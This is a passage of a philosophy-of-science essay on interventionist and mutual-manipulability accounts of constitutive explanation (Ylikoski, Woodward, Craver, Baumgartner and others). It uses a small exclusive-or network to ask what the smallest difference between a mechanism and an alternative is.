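# Interventionist accounts of constitutive explanation: finding the smallest difference between an actual mechanism and its alternatives

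## Constitutive questions, causal models and interventions

A constitutive explanation accounts for what a system can do by describing the system's parts and how they fit together. For example, one can explain how a car engine turns fuel into motion by pointing to its pistons, cylinders and camshaft. In 1984 the philosopher Wesley Salmon distinguished such explanations from etiological ones, which trace the causal history of an event, but he developed only the etiological side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) recounts that later philosophers of mechanism, including Carl Craver, made the constitutive side a main concern. Some of them borrowed from interventionism, which starts from the idea that to know what explains something is to know what would change if one altered it. James Woodward is its best-known philosophical advocate, and the computer scientist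 Judea Pearl worked out much of the mathematics.

Interventionists answer the constitutive question of why a system has one capacity and lacks another by comparing its actual mechanism with one that would have had the other capacity. Any two mechanisms may differ in many irrelevant ways, so it is natural to look for the smallest difference that would give the system the other capacity. The meaning of "smallest" is far from settled. It depends on what counts as a single change, how changes are added up, and when two mechanisms count as similar. Even if these were settled, the smallest difference might not give the best explanation. Philosophers of science and researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks have worked on different parts of the problem, but no single theory appears to join those parts.

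### Three questions about a glass

Ylikoski, in *Causal and constitutive explanation compared*, begins with an ordinary glass and three things one might ask about it:

1. How did it come to be fragile?
2. What makes it fragile?
3. Why did it break?

How the glass became fragile is a question about its causal history, and a good answer describes the process that left it liable to break. Why it broke is also a causal question, answered by identifying a trigger, such as a hammer blow or a high note. Only "What makes it fragile?" is constitutive. Its answer concerns the molecules in the glass and the bonds between them, not earlier events. People easily confuse the constitutive question with the historical one because they ask both in the same words, "Why is the glass fragile?" A glassmaker who replies by describing how the glass cooled may be telling the truth without explaining what makes it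 fragile. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science similarly distinguishes the question of how a mental capacity came into existence from the question of how human beings encode memories of particular episodes, which calls for a breakdown of that capacity into organised working parts.

Ylikoski argues that constitutive explanations explain causal capacities, meaning what a system would do in specified circumstances. A glass is therefore fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Claims about capacities usually leave the circumstances unstated. When people call something fragile, they assume room temperature and ordinary blows, so an iron bar does not count as fragile even though it would probably break if someone cooled it far enough and then hit it. Much of the literature on mechanisms aims to explain a system's "behaviour", but Ylikoski objects that this word covers both the capacity and the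 event on a particular occasion.

He gives each kind of explanation a schema. In slightly simplified wording:

- **Event:** *e* happened in circumstances *R* because of events *c1* to *cn* and their arrangement in space and time.
- **Capacity:** system *S* has capacity *k* in circumstances *T* because of its components *s1* to *sn* and their organisation *O*.

The likeness between the two sentences helps to explain why philosophers have confused them. But a cause is separate from its effect, and causal processes take time. A capacity is not separate from the parts and organisation that underlie it, which Ylikoski calls its basis, and if a change in the basis changes the capacity, it does so at the same instant. This comes close to saying that the capacity is its basis, but Ylikoski does not go that far, because different objects can be fragile for different reasons. If fragility were identical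 with both molecular structure A and molecular structure B, then A and B would be identical with each other, which is absurd.

Weinberger, a philosopher of science, thinks that participants in the debate have been too quick to grant that constitutive mechanistic explanations are distinct from causal ones. This doubt deserves to be taken seriously. If a system is described as a relation between inputs and outputs, its components are causal intermediates between the two, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and explaining by intermediates is ordinary causal explanation. Ylikoski's distinction seems to survive this objection because it rests on what is being explained. A chain of intermediates explains how a particular input led to a particular output, whereas a capacity also covers inputs that never occur. Ylikoski still considers the two kinds of explanation related and calls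 them two sides of the same causal coin.

### Variables, equations and ideal interventions

Interventionists represent dependence with structural equation models, which McDonald describes compactly in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*. A model's variables are features that can take at least two values, such as whether a door is open or whether a neuron fires. The model takes the values of some variables as given. Every other variable has an equation that determines its value from the values of its direct causes, or "parents". The equations run in only one direction. Given Y := 1 − X, setting X to 0 makes Y equal 1, but setting Y does not change X.

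In Pearl's treatment, intervening on a variable means replacing its equation with a constant and leaving every other equation alone. In a small model from McDonald, X is 1, Y := 1 − X, and Z := max(X, Y), so Y is 0 and Z is 1. If we set X to 0, Y becomes 1 and Z stays at 1, so by that test alone X makes no difference to Z. But if we also hold Y at 0, setting X to 0 changes Z to 0. This is why McDonald defines a parent by what happens when one changes a single variable while holding all the others fixed.

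Striking out one equation makes sense only if the others still hold. Philosophers call this property modularity, and critics of interventionism object that many ordinary causal systems lack it. Kuorikoski (2008), in *Varieties of Modularity for Causal and Constitutive Explanations*, replies that an explanation always uses a model of some specific causal structure, never the system as a whole. These models differ in their modularity, and what one can explain with a model depends on how modular it is.

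Setting a variable is different from observing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, barometer readings and storms are correlated because atmospheric pressure causes both. Someone who sees the needle fall should therefore expect a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand gives no reason to expect one.

Pearl's definition has a drawback for anyone who wants to use interventions to say what causation is. An intervention on X must leave every other mechanism intact, and that includes whatever mechanism links X to Y, which is the very thing in question. Woodward, partly in joint work with Christopher Hitchcock, gets round this by placing conditions on the intervention itself. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a drug (X) helps patients recover (Y), and let I be whatever she does to determine who takes it. I is an ideal intervention,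 or a "surgical" one, if it meets four conditions:

- I alone determines whether a patient takes the drug. The patient's own habits and wishes no longer have any influence on it.
- I does not affect recovery by a route that bypasses the drug. If the mere act of treatment cheers patients up and speeds their recovery (the placebo effect), I fails this condition.
- I has no cause that also affects recovery by a route around the drug. A doctor who picks the strongest-looking patients breaks this condition, because strength influences both her choice and their recovery.
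- I leaves the other causes of recovery at the values they had, apart from those through which the drug itself works.

An intervention doesn't have to involve a human being; a natural event counts if it meets the conditions. Because the conditions are themselves causal, they can't reduce causation to anything simpler, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges. The circularity is arguably not vicious, because none of the four conditions presupposes that the drug works or that it doesn't.

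In *Mechanisms revisited*, Woodward (2011) counts X as causally relevant to Y when at least one possible intervention on X would change Y or the probabilities of its values. He admits that this conveys little information. Someone who knows only that aspirin causes headache relief in this sense knows nothing about the circumstances in which it does so. We usually want to know which changes in X go with which changes in Y, and an equation can specify this.

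On Woodward's view, explaining something means answering "what-if-things-had-been-different" questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* illustrates this with the electric field around a long straight wire. A physicist derives the field from Coulomb's law, the shape of the wire and the distribution of charge along it, and can work out in the same way what the field would have been if the wire had been twisted into a loop or flattened into a plane. The wire's colour is not part of the explanation, because changing it would not alter the field. Similarly, a man's birth control pills do not explain why he fails to get pregnant, because he would not get pregnant without them either. The answers hold only over some range of changes. For example, a spring pulls back in proportion to its extension until it is stretched too far and breaks.

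Ylikoski applies the idea to constitution. Here one imagines changing the properties of the parts or their organisation and looks for a different capacity as a result.

### A network that computes exclusive or

A very small artificial neural network is enough to put these ideas to work. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is 0 or 1. Two hidden units, h1 and h2, sit between the inputs and the output y. A unit has the value 1 when it fires and 0 when it does not, and three structural equations govern the whole:

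- h1 := 1 if x1 + x2 ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise
- h2 := 1 if x1 + x2 ≥ 2, and 0 otherwise
- y := 1 if h1 − h2 ≥ 1, and 0 otherwise

| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

So h1 fires when at least one input is on, h2 fires only when both are, and h2 then cancels the effect of h1 on the output. The output is 1 when exactly one input is on, which makes the function an exclusive or. An inclusive or would also give 1 when both inputs are on. A weight is the number by which a unit multiplies an incoming signal, and a threshold is the sum the unit must reach to fire. In the rule for y, h1 has weight 1, h2 has weight −1 and the threshold is 1.

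The network fits the schema for capacities fairly well. *S* is the network, *k* is the capacity to compute exclusive or, the components are the units, and the organisation is the wiring with its weights and thresholds. Ylikoski uses no equations, so this reading combines his schema with the formal tools of Pearl and Woodward. The columns for x1, x2 and y describe the capacity but don't explain it. Craver and Kaplan, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, call a description of inputs and outputs that omits the relevant inner structure a phenomenal model. A single equation, "y is 1 when x1 and x2 differ", could replace all three equations and match the output of every undisturbed run, but it couldn't be used to work out what happens when h2 breaks.

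An experimenter can interfere with h2 in two importantly different ways. In a **value intervention**, the experimenter holds h2 at 0 and lets everything else run as before. When both inputs are on, h1 fires, h2 stays at 0, and y is 1. On the other three input pairs, h2 would be 0 anyway, so the intervention changes nothing.

Alternatively, the experimenter can leave h2 alone and change its weight in the rule for y from −1 to 0. This is a **mechanism intervention**, since it changes how y depends on other variables. The rule for y becomes "fire if h1 ≥ 1". When both inputs are on, h2 still fires, but this no longer affects y, which is again 1.

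Either procedure, maintained across all four input pairs, makes the network compute inclusive or, but the two have different effects inside the network. If a second output, z, copied h2, the value intervention would keep z off, while the change of weight would not affect it.

Formally, a mechanism intervention generalises Pearl's intervention, which replaces one equation with a constant, by also allowing the replacement to be another function of the parents. Woodward's 2002 definition of a model of a mechanism, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, already allows both kinds of intervention. The model must represent how the overall output varies when someone manipulates the input to a component and when the components themselves change. It must also be possible to change the generalisation governing each component independently of the rest, as it is with the three equations above.

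A mechanism can change without changing the capacity. If the weight on h2 goes from −1 to −½, the sum at y with both inputs on is ½, which is still below the threshold, so the network still computes exclusive or. The same is true for any negative weight. As Ylikoski points out about fragile objects, the same capacity can have many possible bases.

### Capacities and single runs

McDonald distinguishes a "nonspecific" model, which consists of variables and equations, from a "specific" one, which also assigns values to the variables that the equations don't determine. Once x1 and x2 are assigned, the three equations determine the other values, giving a single run of the network, or one row of the table. The capacity covers all four rows, including any that never occur, so it belongs with the nonspecific model.

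In the run with both inputs on, y did not fire because h2 fired. If an experimenter had held h2 at 0, y would have fired. This is a good explanation of that event, but it does not explain why the network computes exclusive or. A network whose output never fires also gives 0 on this input, and so does one whose output fires only when both inputs are off. Of the sixteen functions from two binary inputs to one binary output, eight are compatible with the output of any one run.

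The other rows are no better as a starting point. Exclusive or and inclusive or give the same output for three of the four input pairs. On those pairs, there is no difference in output to explain when someone asks why the network computes exclusive or rather than inclusive or (the alternative, which philosophers call the foil).

Comparing all four runs helps to describe the capacity, but the rules have to explain it. When we explain a single run by saying that h2 fired and kept y silent, we take the weight of −1 for granted. When we explain the capacity, we have to cite that weight. The network computes exclusive rather than inclusive or because y gives h2 a negative weight, and with a weight of 0 the capacity would have been different. To show this, we have to work out what a second set of equations would do across the whole range of inputs, so we are comparing two mechanisms. An intervention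 on a value can also give us an alternative mechanism if it is kept in place. Holding h2 at 0 for one run changes one event, but holding it at 0 for every input amounts to giving the network the rule h2 := 0.

Comparing mechanisms in this way still differs from tracing an effect back to its cause. Suppose that an engineer changes the weight to 0 at noon and that no input arrives until one o'clock. The network loses its capacity for exclusive or at noon, without the delay that would separate a cause from a distant effect. McDonald requires the variables in a model to stand for distinct things that are logically, conceptually and metaphysically independent, so that no intervention represents an impossibility. A network's full set of rules and its capacity fail that requirement, since nobody could change the capacity while keeping every rule the same. In Ylikoski's terms, any conceivable intervention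 on the basis is also an intervention on the system. Woodward's four conditions assume two separate variables with a possible causal route from one to the other, so they do not apply as they stand to a weight and the capacity it helps to make up. This is a problem for any interventionist account of constitution, including Craver's mutual manipulability account, which relies on experiments that change the whole through its parts and the parts through the whole.

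## Intervening on a whole and on its parts

Most parts of a thing contribute nothing to any given capacity it has. A car's ashtray, for example, does not help it move. Anyone who explains a thing's capacity by its parts therefore needs a way to tell which parts matter. Craver offered one in *Explaining the Brain* (2007), based on what neuroscientists do in the laboratory.

*Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) illustrates the method with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when someone touches its head. Researchers can test whether a touch-sensitive neuron called ALML belongs to the mechanism in three ways. They can silence the neuron, tap the head and see whether the worm still reverses. They can inject current into the neuron and see whether the worm reverses. Or they can tap the head and record from the neuron while the worm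 backs up. The first two experiments are bottom-up, because researchers act on a part and watch the whole. The third is top-down, because they set the whole going and watch the part.

Craver's mutual manipulability account turns this practice into a criterion. What a part does is constitutively relevant to what the whole does if three things hold:

- The part belongs to the whole.
- Some ideal intervention on the part's activity changes what the whole does.
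- Some ideal intervention on what the whole does changes the part's activity.

A part is irrelevant if one can't change the whole by changing the part and can't change the part by changing the whole either.

These conditions leave a gap when changing the part changes the whole but changing the whole does not change the part. Craver and his co-authors hold that the account gives no verdict in such a case, and that critics who read it as a complete definition make a logical error. *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation* (Baumgartner and Casini 2025) gives the critics some support by showing that Craver applies the account more strictly than he words it. For example, blood flow in the brain rises when people perform cognitive tasks. Craver treats one failed bottom-up experiment as enough to exclude this rise from the mechanism, because preventing it would not stop anyone from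 performing the task.

### The impossibility argument

The most influential objection to mutual manipulability is that nobody could ever carry out the top-down half of it. Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, derive this from assumptions that Craver and most other philosophers of mechanism accept:

1. **Supervenience.** What the whole does cannot change unless what some part does changes as well.
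2. **Non-causality.** A whole and the parts that constitute it do not cause each other's behaviour. They overlap in space and time and change together, as a cause and its effect do not.
3. **Surgicality.** An ideal intervention on the whole, made to test its influence on a part, must reach that part only by way of the whole.
4. **Top-down requirement.** A part is constitutively relevant only if some ideal intervention on the whole changes it.

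If an intervention changes the whole, Supervenience implies that at least one part changes too. Woodward's theory then implies that the intervention causes both changes, which could happen in only three ways: it might change the whole, which then changes the part; it might change the part, which then changes the whole; or it might change both by separate routes. Non-causality excludes the first two. The third is a fat-handed intervention, which Surgicality forbids. So no ideal intervention on a whole can change the parts that constitute it, and the Top-down requirement then implies that parts never constitute a whole.

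Baumgartner and Gebharter's example is the Mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Certain cells release potassium ions, the pressure in them drops, and their tissue collapses. The touch is a common cause of the folding and the changes in the cells, although it looks like a top-down intervention on the folding. The leaves can't fold without some such change in the cells, so the touch doesn't affect the cells by way of the folding. Anything else that makes the leaves fold is also a common cause of both.

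If mutual manipulability is only a sufficient condition, as Craver insists, the Top-down requirement is not part of it and the absurd conclusion does not follow. But he is left with a sufficient condition that no part could meet.

The argument still allows some interventions that change a part without changing the whole. In the small network from the previous section, changing h2's weight in the rule for y from −1 to −½ alters a part but leaves the network's capacity to compute exclusive or unchanged. Baumgartner and Casini (2017), in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution*, allow for such interventions but point out that they reveal nothing about constitution, because the whole stays the same. An intervention has to change both the part and the whole to be informative about constitution.

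The objection doesn't depend much on Supervenience either. Craver and his co-authors think it misreads how the experiments work, but they grant that it can be stated using parthood alone. They borrow an example from David Lewis, in which speaking a whole sentence does not cause the speaker to say its first half. Likewise, the neuron's firing is part of the worm's reversing, so the reversing can't cause the firing.

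### Giving up non-causality, or loosening the definition

Bert Leuridan (2012) drops Non-causality. He argues that, on Woodward's account of causation, mutual manipulability is causation in both directions, so constitutive relevance is an unusual kind of causal relevance. This position is consistent, and Baumgartner and Gebharter concede that it blocks their argument. But it implies an instantaneous causal loop between every whole and each of its constituents, which few philosophers of mechanism have been willing to accept.

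Woodward later relaxed Surgicality. His amended definition lets an intervention on one variable also change the variables on which it supervenes, so touching the Mimosa now counts as an intervention on the folding. But he defines causes in terms of interventions, so the folding then also counts as a cause of the ion release. Baumgartner and Gebharter respond by also requiring a cause to change before its effect. Wholes and parts change together, so they no longer count as cause and effect, and mutual manipulability becomes possible without contradiction.

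It also loses its value as evidence. If every informative intervention changes the whole and the part by separate routes, the intervention alone explains why they change together, and there is no need to suppose that one constitutes the other. Several philosophers have still tried to get evidence of constitution from fat-handed interventions.

### Constitution from fat-handed interventions

Felipe Romero (2015) keeps the first three assumptions but rejects the fourth, because he thinks constitution never required ideal interventions. Krickel (2018), in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, reconstructs his criterion as follows. A part is constitutively relevant to a whole if every intervention on the whole also changes some component directly, and every intervention on that part also changes the whole directly. Requiring this of every intervention rules out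 accidental cases. One blow from a huge hammer may stop a moving car and destroy its windscreen, but people can also break a windscreen without stopping the car.

Krickel's best objection is that Romero's requirement on the parts is too strong. A capacity can have more than one basis, so it must be possible to change a component without changing the capacity. Changing the weight to −½ is an example, though the application to networks is not hers. Since that change makes no difference to the capacity, Romero's criterion would imply that the weight is irrelevant to it, although setting the same weight to 0 destroys the capacity. If Romero kept only his requirement on the whole, which is roughly the criterion that Baumgartner and Gebharter propose, a list containing the engine and the windscreen would meet it, because every intervention that stops the car changes something on the list.

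Baumgartner and Casini's no de-coupling theory of 2017 has a remedy for the windscreen. They accept that nobody can intervene surgically on a whole so as to change its constituents, and they treat this impossibility as the very mark of constitution. A part is constitutively relevant to a whole if it belongs to some set of variables that meets four conditions:

- **Parthood.** The variables in the set describe the behaviour of parts of the whole.
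- **Coupling.** Every cause of the whole's behaviour is also, by a separate route, a cause of a change in at least one member of the set.
- **Minimality.** If one removes any member, the remaining set no longer meets the coupling condition.
- **No de-coupling.** The coupling survives however many further causes one brings into the analysis.

Their example is a cruising car, whose engine, transmission and turning wheels constitute the cruise. The engine also runs the air conditioning, so switching the engine on or off affects both the air conditioning and the cruise. Similarly, an accident can warp the ashtray as well as stop the car. But if the air conditioning and the ashtray are removed from the list of parts, it is still true that any change to the cruise changes something on the list. Minimality, which here means that the list contains no superfluous parts, therefore excludes them. It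 doesn't identify the smallest change that would give the car a different capacity.

The theory's main strength is that it would explain why researchers kept failing to find a surgical cause of the whole. For any finite body of data, a model with only common causes and no constitution can fit just as well, but it gives no reason why such a cause should not eventually turn up. Baumgartner and Casini infer that no crucial experiment for constitution is possible, even under ideal conditions. An ideal experiment can establish that one thing causes another, but a claim of constitution only gains support as attempts to separate the whole from its parts keep failing.

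Krickel doubts that scientists reason in this way. She also thinks that if a purely causal model always fits the data, one might wonder why anyone should look for a further relation. She objects, too, that fat-handedness accounts represent the whole by a single variable. An action potential (the electrical pulse of a nerve cell) has a rate of rise, a peak, a rate of decline and a period of recovery, and different components matter to different aspects of it. If one variable represents all of these, we learn at most that a component is relevant to some aspect of the pulse. This objection seems right, and it applies to any account that describes the capacity vaguely. It is much weaker when we ask why a system has one capacity rather than another, because in asking this we specify which difference we want explained.

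### One target on each level

Baumgartner and Casini, who had helped develop no de-coupling, then joined Krickel in looking for a kind of fat-handed intervention that could settle in a single experiment whether a part is a constituent. *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution* (Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel 2018) defines a horizontally surgical intervention as one that changes a part and the whole at the same time and directly changes no more than one behaviour on each level below the whole, so that it is fat-handed between levels but surgical within each. The paper argues that a part is a constituent if such an intervention on it exists and changes the whole.

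The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the part is not a constituent. The whole has changed, so some real constituent on the same level as the part must have changed at the same moment. Simultaneous changes can't cause one another, so the intervention must have changed both the part and the constituent directly. That makes two direct targets on one level, which the definition rules out.

Suppose, for example, that someone pricks a rat's hippocampus as the rat finds its way through a water maze. The needle disrupts the map of the surroundings that the hippocampus generates, and it also alters the oxygen level in a nearby blood vessel. On the usual view, the firing of neurons constitutes the map-making and the oxygen plays no part in it. If so, the needle must have changed the firing as well as the oxygen, so the intervention was not horizontally surgical and can't support the claim that the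 oxygen is a constituent. The simultaneity requirement excludes a different kind of non-constituent. An amplifier's heat sink warms up because a transistor is working, but only after the transistor has acted, so its temperature does not change at the same moment as the amplification.

This is the most useful of the replies built on fat-handedness for comparing mechanisms, because it specifies what an intervention must leave unchanged. But its proof assumes that whenever a whole changes, some constituent changes on every lower level. We also have to know that the intervention changed nothing else on the part's own level, which we rarely do in a brain. Baumgartner and his co-authors claim only to have shown that the condition is sufficient. They are tempted to treat it as necessary too, but admit that such a definition would share a weakness of Woodward's theory of causation, namely that the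 required interventions may not always exist. For example, nobody could intervene ideally on the moon to test its effect on the tides.

The practical difficulty is much smaller in an artificial network. An engineer can set h2's weight to 0 without altering any other part, and the network immediately loses its capacity to compute exclusive or. If we count a weight as a "behaviour", which stretches the account's terms, the weight passes the account's test.

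### Components between input and output

Totte Harinen pointed out that the top-down experimenter never intervenes on the whole. When she taps the worm's head, the tap is an input that comes before anything the mechanism does. If we describe the phenomenon as a path from an input to an output, the experiments involve three variables instead of two, and they test whether a component lies between the input and the output. His solution rejects the Top-down requirement by reinterpreting the experiments. It needs no fat-handed intervention, because each experiment tests an ordinary causal claim.

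Craver, Glennan and Povich built their revised account on this idea in 2021. They call it matched interlevel experiments, and it has four conditions, which together are meant to be enough to establish that a part is constitutively relevant:

- **Inhibition.** When researchers supply the input and prevent the part's activity, the output changes or fails to occur.
- **Stimulation.** When they stimulate the part's activity, the output occurs.
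- **Top-down activation.** When they supply the input and the output follows, they also detect the part's activity.
- **Matching.** The activity that they inhibit or stimulate is of the same kind as the activity that they detect, and its values fall in an overlapping range.

Matching is necessary because the same word can describe different activities. Suppose that ALML fires in oscillating bursts when a hair touches the worm's head, and that an experimenter drives the neuron with a steady train of 80 pulses a second. The experimenter might record both as "activation", but they are different activities. Activities can also differ in degree. Brushing the head makes the neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can make it fire so fast that it dies. Both causal claims are true, but brushing the head can't kill the neuron. Without matching, one might wrongly conclude that brushing leads to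 cell death by making the neuron fire faster.

According to Craver and his co-authors, causal betweenness makes a part constitutively relevant: the input contributes to producing the part's activity, which contributes to producing the output. The experiments are evidence for this, but findings about timing or about what is connected to what can also be evidence. Craver and his co-authors admit that their conditions miss some components, including redundant ones, such as the second of two kidneys. Another example is the bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the spindle between the pedals. Without it, pedalling doesn't move the bicycle. But pedalling does not change the bracket, and one can't propel the bicycle by "stimulating" it.

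The exclusive-or network shows how the conditions can miss something an explanation needs, though Craver and his co-authors don't discuss artificial networks. Let the input be both units on and the output be y's silence. Holding h2 at 0 makes y fire, and forcing h2 to fire keeps y silent. When both inputs are on and y is silent, h2 is firing, which matches the value we forced on it. So h2 meets the conditions. But h2 acts on y through a weight of −1, which stays the same on every input, so no recording will show it responding to one. The conditions therefore pick out a unit that carries the influence on a given run but miss the weight, which any explanation of why the network computes exclusive or has to include.

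Krickel's own solution also relies on time, but she divides the phenomenon into stages instead of reducing it to an input and an output. For example, a mouse in a water maze might turn left, which might affect what its hippocampus does a moment later, which might then help the mouse find the hidden platform. The activity of the hippocampus is then causally related to earlier and later stages of the journey, which are distinct from that activity, but not to the journey as a whole. Krickel can therefore interpret mutual manipulability as causal while maintaining that constitutive relevance is not. Baumgartner and Casini suspect that an analysis so close to causation will not give her a distinctly non-causal relation, but they do not argue this in detail.

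### Whether anything constitutive remains

In a criticism of Harinen, Weinberger doubted that constitutive explanations are really distinct from causal ones, and Baumgartner and Casini extended this doubt to matched interlevel experiments in 2025. They argue that, on the new account, looking for constituents is the same as looking for the causes between an input and an output, and statisticians and computer scientists already have well-tested methods for doing that. They add that changing an input or an output does not change the phenomenon, because the phenomenon is the way outputs depend on inputs. Tapping the worm's head changes the input to its locomotion, but changing the locomotion itself would require something like rewiring the worm's brain.

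In the terms of the previous section, matched interlevel experiments are value interventions. We can learn a lot from them about how a network produces its output on a given run, but they don't by themselves compare its mechanism with one that has a different capacity.

Baumgartner and Casini also object that the new account's experiments can never justify the conclusion that something is *not* a constituent, because a part that fails one of the conditions may still be one. This matters for the dispute over whether the mind extends beyond the body. Some philosophers who hold that it does have used matched interlevel experiments to argue that a wearable device and the holograms it produces are components of a human cognitive process. Because these experiments can support such claims but never count against them, they are not a neutral test.

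They also find causal betweenness ambiguous. On one reading, a part is between input and output if it lies on a causal path from one to the other. But then the top-down experiment and either bottom-up experiment would be enough to show betweenness, and matching would be unnecessary.

On another reading, the input must be able to affect the output through the part. Baumgartner and Casini construct a system that passes every test without meeting this standard. It has two intermediate parts, A and B, and a background condition with three settings. In the first setting, B is on whatever the input is, and the output requires both A and B. In the second, B is enough to produce the output, but the input has no influence on B. In the third, the input turns B on, but the output depends on A alone. An experimenter who inhibits B in the first setting, stimulates it in the second and records from it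 in the third will get the result each test requires. But the input does not affect the output through B in any of the settings.

On the last reading, a part also counts as a constituent if it modulates the path without being on it, as the bicycle's bracket does. But gravity and a moderate temperature are also standing conditions of cycling, so they would become constituents of it. The natural way to exclude them is to require that constituents be parts of the bicycle. Craver and his co-authors can't easily add this requirement, because they dropped the parthood condition as unnecessary and blamed the earlier trouble partly on the assumption that there is always a definite whole whose behaviour is in question.

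Craver and his co-authors can answer some of these objections. They never claimed that their test could establish irrelevance, so the objection that it can't is only that the test does too little, though this is fair given what Craver wanted in 2007 and what others now use the test for. Requiring one more experiment than strictly necessary is hardly a fault in laboratory work. The example with three settings depends on the background changing between experiments, and Baumgartner and Casini recommend a standard test in a stable background. Craver and his co-authors could add that requirement with little change to their account. The problem with standing conditions is more serious. In 2021 they allowed that there may be more than one way for something to lie causally between an input and an output, but they did not say what would include the bracket and exclude gravity. This is the most important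 gap for a theory of alternative mechanisms, because weights and thresholds are standing conditions.

Ylikoski avoids these difficulties by denying that manipulation characterises constitution. Intervening on a capacity's basis is already intervening on the system, so the first is not a means to the second in the way that flipping a switch is a means to turning on a lamp. He keeps interventionism's comparison between the actual system and one whose parts or organisation are different.

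Most of the writers above assume that if an ideal intervention on one thing changes another, the first must be a cause of the second. Nicholas Emmerson rejects this. He defends what he calls intervention liberalism, the view that possible interventions can characterise some explanations that are not causal. Liberalism alone does not make a surgical intervention on the whole possible, because an intervention on the whole still reaches the parts by a separate route. It does seem to help with interventions on the parts. If the routes from an intervention may include non-causal dependence, then someone who changes a weight changes the capacity only by way of the weight, and the intervention is not fat-handed. The whole would then depend on its parts, without the mutual dependence that Craver wanted. An explanation of why a system has one capacity rather than another needs only this one-way dependence.

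### One change, described twice

Suppose an engineer sets h2's weight in the rule for y to 0. This changes two variables, one for the weight and one for the network's capacity to compute exclusive or, which raises the question of whether she intervened once or twice. Baumgartner and Casini draw the causal graph with two routes from her action, one to the weight and one to the capacity. They defend this by arguing that the whole and its parts are not identical. Woodward objects to calling such an action a common cause, because he thinks one must be able to fix the effects of a common cause independently of each other. That is impossible here, because setting this weight to 0 and leaving everything else in the network alone removes the capacity.

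Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel quote Woodward's view that an intervention on a higher-level variable is automatically an intervention on whatever it supervenes on. This is the consideration that matters when we count the changes an intervention makes. Craver and his co-authors draw a related distinction between ordinary fat-handed interventions, which happen to affect two things that could have varied separately, and changing a part and thereby the whole, which is fat-handed by metaphysical necessity. A hammer blow that breaks a transistor and a heat sink does two separate pieces of damage, since either could have survived without the other. An engineer who changes a capacity by changing a weight makes one change, which we can describe as a new weight or as a new capacity.

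If we counted a change to a part and the accompanying change to the whole as two changes, the size of the difference between two mechanisms would depend on how many levels we chose to describe. Adding a variable for the whole layer of units, and another for the network, would make the same altered weight count as a larger change, even though we had intervened on nothing else. Counting only changes to the whole would be no better, because "make the network compute inclusive or" describes a result without specifying how to get it. We could set the weight to 0, or raise h2's threshold from 2 to 3 so that it never fires. These are different interventions, and each makes one change to one part.

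## Choosing the alternative mechanism

The network could have computed any of fifteen functions other than exclusive or, and infinitely many settings of its weights and thresholds would produce each of them. Anyone looking for the smallest difference between the network and an alternative has to decide which alternatives to consider. The choice depends partly on what they want to explain and partly on what they count as a possible network.

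### Fact, foil and field

When people ask why something is so, they usually want to know why it is so rather than otherwise. Philosophers call what is so the fact and the alternative the foil. Ylikoski (2001), in *Understanding Interests and Causal Explanation*, presented a contrastive theory of causal explanation, and he later applied the idea to constitution. He argues that we explain some aspect of a system or an event, never the whole, and that naming a foil makes clear which aspect we mean. He thinks people ought to have a foil in mind, though he doesn't claim they always do. Scientists who try to name one often find that they were asking several questions at once. Ylikoski welcomes this because smaller questions are easier to answer. For example, "Why does the network compute exclusive or?" could be as many as fifteen questions.

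A foil can be real or imagined. We might ask why an object differs from another that is otherwise like it, or why it lacks a property we expected it to have. Naming the foil also helps separate constitutive questions from historical ones. The constitutive question "Why is this glass fragile rather than tough?" compares two capacities, so we answer it with facts about the glass's molecules. If we instead ask "Why did this glass become fragile rather than stay tough?", we are comparing two courses of events, and the question is historical.

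Every contrast also has a background. J. L. Mackie suggested that when we ask what caused an explosion, we want to know what distinguishes this occasion from others, within some range, on which nothing exploded. Whatever these occasions share belongs to what he called the causal field and is not a candidate for the cause. If the room contained air every time, the air is part of the field.

Ylikoski argues that constitutive explanations have a field too. Suppose that you and a friend have laptops of the same model, but yours is much slower at heavy computing tasks. The keyboards and hard drives are the same, so they belong to the constitutive field and don't explain the difference in speed, even though your laptop couldn't do the tasks without some of these shared parts. The laptops differ in that one has a sticker on it and your friend's has twice as much memory. We know from experience with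 other computers, and from the theory of how they work, that of these two differences, only memory affects speed.

Ylikoski writes the general form as "a [a*] explains b [b*] in the context U", meaning that a rather than a* explains b rather than b*, given the background U. For example, having this much memory rather than twice as much explains why your laptop is slow rather than quick, given everything it shares with your friend's faster laptop. To find such an explanation, he recommends listing the differences and testing whether each one can bring about the contrast. You could remove half the memory from your friend's laptop and see whether it becomes as slow as yours. If none of the differences passes the test, the next step is to describe the contrast more precisely and try again.

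The example works well because the two laptops are so alike. If your friend's laptop were a different make, nearly every part would differ and little would be left in the field.

### From causes to components

In *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991), Peter Lipton proposed the difference condition, which requires an explanation of why P rather than Q to cite a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q. Suppose Jones has paresis, a late effect of syphilis that most people with syphilis never get, and Smith does not. Jones's syphilis explains why Jones rather than Smith has paresis if Smith never had syphilis, but not if Smith had it too, although it is a cause of Jones's illness either way.

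Lipton's condition is about causes and events, so it must be adjusted to apply to components. *Mechanisms and constitutive relevance* (Couch, 2011) sets a precedent by using Mackie's theory of causation to separate the relevant parts of a mechanism from the irrelevant ones. The natural way to adapt Lipton's condition is to replace the cause with a feature of the parts or their organisation, and the history with the basis of the capacity. The adapted condition works for the laptops, because your laptop's small memory contributes to its slowness and your friend's laptop has no corresponding shortage.

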